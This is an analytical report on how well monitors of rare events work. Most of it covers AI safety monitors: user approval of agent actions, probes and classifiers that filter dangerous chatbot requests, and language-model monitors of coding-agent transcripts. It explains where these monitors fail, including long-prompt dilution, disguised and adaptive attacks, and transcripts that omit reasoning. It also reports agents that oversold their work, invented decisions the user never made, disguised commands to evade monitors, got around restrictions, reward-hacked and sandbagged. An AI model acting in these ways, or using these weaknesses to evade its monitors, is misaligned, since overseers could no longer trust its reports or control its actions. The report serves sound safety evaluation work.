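Making a monitor more reliable can create the opposite problem, automation complacency, as it did with the safety driver in Tempe. Higher precision should make reviewers take alarms more seriously, but it may also make them too quick to assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm. Radiologists seem to have done this when computer-aided detection left a lesion unmarked.

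### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

A baggage screener may never see a real bomb in an entire career. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to report it and then learns that the threat was fake. Airports use the method both to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too many threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

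Threat image projection measures recall during ordinary work, which is hard to do for most monitors of rare events. Evans and colleagues applied the same principle to mammograms and suggested that hospitals could use it as a routine audit.

The evidence that threat image projection improves detection is more mixed. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback increased the detection of rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms, as would happen if people had become more willing to report a target. Wolfe's review mentions some evidence that these bursts help airport screeners. Threat image projection also provides extra targets and feedback, but it spreads them thinly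 over a shift. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity compared with a second reading of every image.

The method also can't show how well screeners would detect a threat unlike those in the image library. The Illinois News Bureau describes an experiment in which 16 young adults practised finding knives in X-rayed luggage. They improved, but this did not carry over to knives of other sizes. Riz à Porta and colleagues add that some projected images look unrealistic because of visible artefacts or implausible combinations of bag and weapon. A screener who learns to spot the artefacts would score well without getting better at finding weapons.

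A good average can conceal poor detection of rare items. In data from an airport-screening game, players found 92% of illegal items of types that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those of types that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If a screener had the same two detection rates, and 5% of the test threats projected onto the X-ray images were of the very rare types, the screener's overall score would still be 89%. An airport could report detection rates for rare types separately and keep adding new types, but it can't test screeners on a threat that nobody has thought of.

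### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents often ask their users for permission before actions such as editing files or sending messages. This makes the user a monitor who has to spot the occasional harmful request among many routine ones. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, accepted 93% of its permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

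These figures don't prove that users are careless. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything. To find out whether they notice danger, someone has to plant a dangerous request.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

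Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. That is barely above the 3% of all requests that ordinary users reject, so by then the testers may have hardly been reading. The decline looks like alarm fatigue, though some of it may occur because careless testers click faster and so reach 50 requests sooner. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing manual approval with its own classifier. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers to be a dependable safeguard.

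Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information for a sound decision. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

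Fewer approval requests may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

| Permission system | Requests per person | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
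|---|---|---|
| The user decides on every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the user | 10 | 54% |
| The user sets rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 10.9 | 40% |

The model in the second row referred all 7 out-of-scope actions to the user and only 3 of the others. This raised the share of requests that concerned out-of-scope actions from 39% to 70%, yet users approved slightly more of those actions, 46% compared with 40%. That difference could be chance, and 18 requests are probably too few to cause much fatigue. But the result is a reason not to assume that people will decide better once software has removed most of the harmless requests.

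People who set their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. When users decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was out of scope but hardly alarming. Excluding that action, they approved 32% of the out-of-scope requests. Such requests were also presumably far more common in Yan's simulation than they would be in real use. If the low-prevalence effect applies here, people would miss more of them in practice, although they might take more care with their own money and messages.

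Past approvals are also a poor guide to what users want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their permission decisions. How closely practitioners checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. A permission system that learned from such approvals could automatically allow dangerous actions because a user had once approved a request while tired.

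## Filters for dangerous requests to chatbots

AI companies also monitor what people ask their models to do. Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, but a few are for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Companies train their models to refuse these, but the training is unreliable, so some add a filter that checks each request and can block it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of filter for requests about cyberattacks. The researchers, at Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, wanted a filter that used little enough computing power to run on every request to Gemini, the company's language model. Harmful requests about cyberattacks are hard to detect because they can look much like questions from people defending a network.

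### Language models and activation probes as filters

One kind of filter is a second language model prompted to classify each user request as dangerous or not. Such a filter works fairly well on unfamiliar kinds of text, but if it is about as large as the model it protects, it can double the computation needed for each request.

The other kind of filter is an activation probe. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The protected model computes them anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The DeepMind probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that a language-model filter needs.

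The simplest version, a linear probe, scores each token by multiplying its activations by learned weights and adding up the results. It averages the scores over the prompt and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold.

### How long prompts dilute the signal

Averaging token scores works badly when a short harmful request is inside a long prompt. Suppose harmful tokens score +3, harmless ones score −1, and the threshold is 0. A harmful request of 20 tokens averages +3 on its own. If the user also pastes in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, which Gemini can accept, the average falls to −0.9999. Small differences in score between harmless files would hide the request's remaining effect on the average.

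An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It computes the weights with the softmax function, which makes each token's weight proportional to the exponential of a learned relevance score and makes the weights add up to 1. This helps, but each additional harmless token still reduces the harmful tokens' share of the total weight. For 20 harmful tokens to get half the total weight among 180 harmless ones, each needs 9 times the weight of a harmless token. Among 900,000 harmless ones, each needs 45,000 times the weight. A probe trained on short prompts has presumably never had to learn such large differences in weight.

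The plain attention probe tested by Kramár and colleagues missed 88% of long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 0.0% on long harmless prompts. These results fit dilution much better than their claim that softmax weighting overtriggers on long prompts, meaning that it causes too many false alarms. Overtriggering could happen if a few of the many harmless tokens got both a large weight and a high score.

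### Taking the highest score

The researchers' fix, MultiMax, uses the highest token score instead of an average. The probe has several sets of learned weights, called heads, and adds together the highest token score from each. In the example above, the maximum stays at +3 no matter how much code surrounds the request.

A filter that flags a prompt when any one token scores above a threshold has more chances to raise a false alarm on a longer prompt. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a 200-token prompt would set off a false alarm 0.02% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Hospital monitors that score a patient every hour have the same problem over a long stay.

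One compromise is to average over short stretches of the prompt and then take the highest average. The probe the researchers selected for further experiments does this with a sliding window of 10 tokens and an attention-weighted average within each window. A harmful passage is then averaged with only a few neighbouring tokens, and a single odd token has less influence than in MultiMax.

### A test that differed from the training data

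The researchers trained most of their probes without long prompts, because including them made training 22 times as expensive. They also left long prompts out of the validation set, the separate data they used to choose each probe's threshold, and included them only in the final test.

The other test sets differed from the training data too. The short everyday prompts for training came from one Google product, and those for validation and testing came from another. The researchers used only non-coding prompts for validation and only coding prompts for testing. Other test sets contained harmless questions about security, conversations that became malicious over several turns, and attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

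This is a much harder test than holding back a random part of the training data, as developers of hate-speech classifiers usually do, but it is still staged. The long "random traffic" was made up of real coding requests that the researchers had padded with public code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. Real users also paste in books, legal files and long conversations, and the false-alarm rate on those could differ.

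The table covers everyday coding prompts and direct requests for help with an attack, in short and long versions. The last three rows show results for language models used as filters.

| Filter | False-alarm rate, short | False-alarm rate, long | Miss rate, short | Miss rate, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
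| Attention probe, switched to maxima after training | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax in training and use | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Selected probe, 10-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% |

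Testing only on short prompts would not have revealed the largest failures. The plain attention probe looks like one of the best filters in the table on short prompts, but it does worse on long ones. Another version of MultiMax, with 20 heads, raised false alarms on 1.1% of short everyday prompts and 82% of long ones. Flash Lite, a language model, missed more than half of the long attacks.

The selected probe did almost as well on long prompts as the attention probe trained on them, so a better design can replace much of that expensive training. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions, tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at ones similar to MultiMax.

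A single summary score can hide a filter's failure on long attacks. Kramár and colleagues ranked filters by a weighted average of their error rates, in which a false alarm on everyday traffic counted 10 times as much as a miss. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks had a weighted error of 3.5%, lower than the 5.4% for the MultiMax probe that missed 0.4% of them. Weighting false alarms heavily is reasonable because real attacks are rare, but a company that expects long attacks should not choose a filter by this score alone.

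The exact percentages are also uncertain. They are consistent with the selected probe missing 7 of about 230 long attacks, so its true miss rate on such prompts could be roughly 1% to 6%. The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on the validation data. Another run would often have done much better on the test, which suggests that validation scores predicted test scores poorly.

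### Combining a probe with a language model

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% is high for a filter that blocks requests. If 1 request in 10,000 were a real attack, only about 1.3% of the requests the selected probe flagged would be real attacks, based on its error rates on short prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share would be only about 3%.

Blocking a request only when both filters flag it can work much better. If their mistakes were independent, the false-alarm rate would be 0.7% × 0.3%, or 0.0021%. Precision would rise to about 80%, while recall would fall from 91% to 84%. In practice, some harmless requests would be hard for both filters to classify, so the gain would be smaller.

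DeepMind's combination, called a cascade, runs the language model on only some requests. The probe has two thresholds. The cascade allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and passes the rest to the language model for a decision.

A cascade in which a probe referred uncertain requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error fell further when the probe referred about 8% of requests. Beyond a certain share, referring more requests made the results worse, so the probe's decisions were apparently better than the language model's on requests where the probe was confident. The evidence for greater accuracy is weaker than the evidence for savings, because the uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap and the researchers chose the best settings by comparing errors on the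 test data, which makes those results slightly optimistic.

A cascade can also miss harmful requests because the language model never checks those that the probe confidently scores as harmless. Developers therefore need to measure the probe's miss rate separately, especially on kinds of prompts that were missing from its training data.

### Harder requests and determined attackers

Results were worse for requests near the boundary between attack and defence, and for attacks that somebody had tried to disguise.

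| Type of request | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| False-alarm rate, harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Miss rate, attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Miss rate, attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Miss rate, attacks disguised by a language model | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

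No filter in the study was best at everything. The selected probe was better than both language models at detecting known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) but worse at detecting newly disguised attacks.

The last row probably understates the danger from a determined attacker. In the final version of that test, the language model disguised each attack once, without learning whether the filter had caught it, whereas a real attacker can try again. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter, and they cite work arguing that preventing such attacks may be impossible.

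Google has nevertheless used the findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini. This is sensible if a filter that stops only unsophisticated attackers is worth the little compute it uses. But the error rates in the tables come from test sets, so they don't measure how many attacks the deployed probes miss.

### What false alarms cost Anthropic

Anthropic has published how often several versions of its filters refuse ordinary traffic. Its constitutional classifiers are language models trained on examples that another model generates from written rules about what to allow and block. The rules for the first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site.

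| Version | Subject of the rules | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | All four types of weapon | About 44% |
| Revised method | All four types of weapon | About 1.74% |
| Revised method, narrower rules | Chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter |
| 2026 successor | All four types of weapon | 0.05% |

Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype. It held up well but refused nearly half of all requests, too many for a usable product. The revised version did better on a sample of the testers' old attacks, but Sharma and colleagues caution that nobody had designed those attacks to defeat it. A miss rate and a false-alarm rate are informative only if they describe the same filter at the same threshold.

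Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It is a cascade in which a probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a language model. The final score combines the outputs of both. The researchers ran the system in silent mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the language model, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe sent on would have gone ahead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

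The cascade probably explains little of the drop in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, which Anthropic reports as an 87% reduction. The two figures come from filters with different rules and thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues found that a filter with the older two-classifier design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one. The cascade's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation, about 1% of the amount used to run the model, down from about 24%.

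In one respect, these filters did better in open deployment than in the staged test. The researchers had set the thresholds of the older design and one of the intermediate designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but both refused a smaller share of real traffic. This may be because WildChat contains more borderline requests than Anthropic's traffic does.

A filter that refuses 0.05% of requests can still have low precision. Since some refusals are correct, 0.05% is the most traffic it could be wrongly refusing. But if 1 request in 10,000 were dangerous and the filter caught all of them, four out of five refusals would be mistakes. Refusals and false alarms are also more common on some subjects than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, and DeepMind's selected probe raised false alarms about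 ten times as often on harmless security questions as on everyday coding prompts. A chemist or a security engineer could find a filter irritating even if most users never notice it.

Anthropic can't tell from the month in silent mode how many dangerous requests the filter missed. To estimate that number, it would have to label a sample of the traffic that the filter allowed, as social media companies do when they measure prevalence.

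### Translating internal activity into text

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, such as requests that concern cyberattacks. Newer tools translate activations into sentences, which could reveal problems that nobody had thought to train a probe for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method from Anthropic. One language model turns an activation into a description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

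This training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so a fluent description may be wrong. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

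Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But in an update on 3 December 2026, its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, said that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team wants to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, including misbehaviour that leaves no sign in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which could weaken monitors that read such reasoning.

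The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about the whole field. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published a day before Anthropic's update, says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. An unreliable translation tool can still help choose which cases deserve a closer look, much as Anthropic's probe does with suspicious exchanges, but letting it decide which cases need no other check would be risky.

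## Monitors that read the transcripts of coding agents

A coding agent can work on its own for hours, running commands, editing files and responding to the results. Its transcript records what the user asked for, what the agent did and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. AI companies have begun to use language models to monitor these transcripts for misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task, getting around a restriction or deleting files without permission. Developers can measure the monitors' false-alarm rates fairly well because ordinary transcripts are plentiful. Miss rates are much less certain because confirmed examples of misbehaviour are scarce and people often disagree about them.

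### How a language model grades a transcript

The simplest monitor of this kind is a language model prompted with the transcript to judge whether the agent misbehaved, either by answering yes or no or by giving a score from 1 to 100. More careful versions add a rubric that defines the misbehaviour and gives a procedure for deciding whether it occurred.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a monitor based on Claude Opus 5 that graded 8,600 real coding sessions. One of its rubrics covers overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. The monitor first lists the agent's claims, such as "all tests pass", then searches the transcript for evidence on each one, such as whether the agent ran the tests and what the output was. A claim counts as overselling if the evidence contradicts it or if the agent never checked what it claims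 to have verified. The monitor also assesses whether an accurate report would have been easy and whether a reasonable user would be misled. Finally, it grades whether the case is severe, based on the consequences or on how blatant the conduct was.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan, but the tool was broken and all 16 questions came back with empty answers. The agent wrote down a dozen decisions the user had never made and saved them for other agents to follow. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent couldn't see it. The agent had written the link and confirmed that the new code was live, so it could reasonably infer that the link worked, but it had not verified this. Under the rubric, this counts as overselling but is a "tough call", meaning that repeated grading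 would go each way about half the time.

The monitor found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset and severe, unauthorized weakening of monitoring or review in 1.9%. A second model then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it. This check removes false alarms but can't recover cases the first model missed, so the percentages are more likely to be too low than too high.

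### What the monitor reads

Whether a monitor needs the chain of thought depends on the misbehaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assembled the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts for testing monitors. It includes 103 runs in which agents engaged in reward hacking without being told to. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is set up or scored instead of doing the task as intended. For example, one agent was told to make a training script faster and linked to the existing model instead of training a new one. Monitors could usually detect such cheating from the agent's code, so access to the chain of thought made little difference.

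It made a large difference for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because a sandbagged answer can look like an honest failure. METR searched its existing runs for natural sandbagging and found none, so it instructed a model to sandbag. METR warns that these staged examples are often obvious.

More information can also make a monitor worse. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* reports that monitors shown only part of a transcript often outperformed those shown all the reasoning and commands. One remedy is to have a model extract the relevant passages before judging them. In one test with a small model, this raised sabotage detection by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method, but helped less in other settings.

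Transcript length is a separate problem, as it was for the Gemini probes. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were almost perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this.

### Differences between monitors

A monitor's performance depends heavily on the model used. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases from question answering, coding and reasoning tasks. Half the cases showed misbehaviour, and the other half were harmless responses to the same requests. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54).

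The prompt matters too. The table shows results for four of the models, first with a prompt that asked only for a verdict and then with one that also required them to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they found.

| Model | Miss rate, verdict only | False-alarm rate, verdict only | Miss rate, with evidence | False-alarm rate, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
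| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mainly trades misses for false alarms. That is true of three of these models, but Qwen3-14B improved on both measures, so a better prompt can sometimes reduce both kinds of error.

False-alarm rates above 30% would make a monitor useless on ordinary traffic. The benchmark probably overstates these rates, because many of its harmless cases are responses to requests that contain a temptation to cheat. It also covers mostly cheap models from 2025, so its results are poor evidence about the best monitors of late 2026.

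Some of the misses may come from the labels. In the sycophancy category, a model answered a question correctly, then switched to a wrong answer after the prompt suggested it. The monitor received only the second answer, so it could not directly determine whether the model had followed the suggestion or made an unrelated mistake.

Training a monitor on known misbehaviour helped only with similar misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on examples of insecure code, which cut its miss rate on such cases from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But it then missed 86% of coding cases in which a model had exploited a loophole in the task, up from 49% before any training. Testing the monitor only on insecure code would not have revealed this. Even after training on the full collection of 153,581 examples, it missed 70% of the loophole cases.

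### OpenAI's internal monitor

OpenAI's largest monitor of this kind with published results covers 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, according to its March 2026 post *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. After an agent has acted, GPT-5.4 Thinking reads everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought. More serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes.

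In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of transcripts. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. It found agents that had disguised commands to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found no sabotage, sandbagging or scheming (secretly pursuing goals of the agent's own).

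At most about 1 transcript in 20,000 therefore led to a moderate alert, but *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of each of the two behaviours it measured in nearly 1 session in 50. OpenAI's agents may behave better, but they are unlikely to behave hundreds of times better, so the two monitors probably count different things. For example, a false report of a successful test may not qualify as a moderate alert at OpenAI. A low alert rate is weak evidence of good behaviour unless the definition of an alert is known.

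The absence of top-level alerts also depends on the monitor's recall. If the monitor catches every case that warrants one, then by the rule of three, zero alerts are compatible with up to about three expected cases in the five months. If it catches only 10% of them, the limit is about 30.

### Why agreement with staff reports doesn't establish recall

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged everything its employees had independently reported, as well as incidents they had not. This shows that the monitor can catch obvious misbehaviour. But *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects that we learn little from this result if employees catch only obvious cases. The made-up numbers below illustrate how misleading the result could be.

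| Type of incident | Total | Reported by staff | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Subtle | 900 | 0 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 190 |

The monitor flags all 20 incidents that staff reported, but its recall is 19%. The share of staff-reported incidents it flags would be a fair estimate of recall only if those incidents were no easier for the monitor to catch than the others. What makes an incident obvious to a person, such as a deleted folder or an openly stated plan, usually makes it obvious to a language model too. The monitor also found incidents that staff had not reported, so the staff reports were incomplete and a poor standard for measuring recall.

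A better estimate would need a labelled sample of unflagged transcripts. One of OpenAI's researchers offered a different reason for confidence in the monitor, arguing that an agent would have to plan how to evade it and that current models tend to reveal such plans in their reasoning. This argument is plausible, but it would no longer hold if models stopped revealing their plans.

OpenAI could also miss incidents in the remaining 0.1% of traffic, which comes mostly from custom or local set-ups. If this traffic resembles the rest, monitoring it would add only about one alert to the 1,000. But agents may behave differently in unusual set-ups, so it could add more.

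Later filters can also discard transcripts that the monitor flags. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a person.

### AISI's trial classifier

In 2025 AISI tested a classifier for detecting transcripts in which an agent knowingly breaks the rules its developer set. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each transcript from 1 to 100. Because people would have to read every flagged transcript, AISI set the threshold to flag about 0.1% of ordinary transcripts.

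At this threshold, recall ranged from 0% to 85% depending on the type of misbehaviour. It was especially low for agents that concealed their aims while sabotaging research or code. On METR's real examples of reward hacking, recall was 7%. METR had found that the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of misbehaving runs, but at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On 20 million transcripts, that rate would produce about a million false alarms.

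The 7% says little about how well the classifier recognised reward hacking. AISI had set the threshold on about 3,000 transcripts, made up of 2,000 chatbot conversations, 471 runs in which agents did honest work and 526 of METR's transcripts. Of METR's transcripts, 26 contained reward hacking. Flagging 0.1% of the collection meant flagging three transcripts, so even a classifier that ranked all 26 above everything else could have caught only three of them, or 12%. The general rule is

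recall ≤ share of transcripts flagged / base rate.

If 2% of sessions contained misbehaviour, a monitor that flagged 0.1% of all sessions could catch at most 5% of those with misbehaviour. This limit would matter less for very rare events, such as an attempt to steal a model. But the reward hacking in AISI's collection may have raised the threshold for flagging every other type of misbehaviour, which would have lowered recall for all types.

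Three flagged transcripts are also too few to set a threshold. They are compatible with a true flagging rate from about 0.02% to 0.3% on similar traffic. Because the scores were whole numbers, moving the threshold by one point could considerably change the share flagged. AISI presented the results as preliminary and had put little effort into improving the prompt.

### When nobody can tell what the agent intended

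AISI's researchers read the transcripts that the classifier flagged at the 0.1% threshold and at a looser one meant to flag about 1%, and judged whether each flag was correct.

| Target share flagged | Transcripts reviewed | Clear misbehaviour | Ambiguous | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 25 | 6 | 14 | 5 |

At the looser threshold, precision was 24% if the ambiguous cases count as false alarms and 80% if they count as misbehaviour. Many of the ambiguous cases were attempts by users to get past a chatbot's safeguards, code that could serve good or bad purposes, or invented answers to a task, which could be lies or mistakes.

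The definition refers to what the agent knew and intended, but the transcript mainly shows what it did. Suppose an agent's code creates a security hole by using a database function that doesn't filter out malicious input. If the agent writes in its chain of thought that the hole is a welcome chance to escape, the case is clear. Without that sentence, the same code could be an ordinary oversight, and two careful reviewers could reasonably label it differently.

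Strange behaviour can be hard to interpret. In one of OpenAI's examples, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent began replying with text that looked like instructions to the sender, including a demand to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this was more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate anyone. Some readers of its post thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

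This ambiguity makes it hard to test the classifier against a determined adversary. If testers remove every sign of intent from a transcript, the classifier may well fail to flag it, but people may no longer agree that the transcript shows misbehaviour. AISI therefore distinguishes such classifiers from monitors meant to prevent a particular harm, such as the deletion of a model. For those monitors, testers can check in an isolated environment whether the harm occurred, whatever the agent intended.

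### Claude Code's auto mode

OpenAI's monitor reads transcripts after the fact, but the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks an action before it runs and can block it. Anthropic lets some actions through without a check, such as reading files or editing them inside the user's project. The classifier reviews the rest in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about that action at more length and makes the final decision.

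The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Leaving these out prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and it keeps out malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages. When Anthropic added the explanations and outputs, the classifier did worse on real cases, which fits the finding that monitors can do better when they read less.

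Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary commands from its employees, on real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 cases) | Real overeager actions missed (52 cases) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

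The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but roughly tripled misses in both test sets. This tradeoff is sensible for a tool that checks every risky command, since a false alarm usually leads to only one retry by the agent.

The classifier missed 17% of the real cases, three times its miss rate on the synthetic ones. Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number". With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, but even 9% is higher than the synthetic rate.

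The figure may still be too low. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out anything that nobody noticed, as OpenAI's staff reports do. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and choose what the classifier reads, which tends to make the result look better. It has since tested auto mode on incidents from 2026, which the next section covers.

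### Real cases and synthetic ones

The two sets contain different kinds of misbehaviour, so the gap between 17% and 5.7% doesn't show that realism alone makes cases harder. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes and the agent overwrites the project's shared history, it is debatable whether the request covered that. Sending passwords to an unknown website is much easier to judge, because hardly any request would authorise it.

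OpenAI's comparable reviewer for its coding agent Codex also did worse on overeager actions, even though all the test cases were synthetic. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it missed 9.7% of overeager actions but only 0.7% of attacks by hidden instructions across three categories. Adding destructive deletions and data tampering raises the second figure to 9.8%, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed with its assessment that the missed cases were not serious enough to block.

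Trębacz and colleagues used real traffic only to measure how often the reviewer approved requests. It approved 99.1% of those that users had already approved, so it rarely blocks what users would allow. But a user's approval is weak evidence that a request is harmless, since Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been dangerous requests that the reviewer was right to stop.

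Synthetic tests can still help developers improve a monitor. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into real coding transcripts and shared some of those that auto mode had missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether the agent was sending code to a public destination. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

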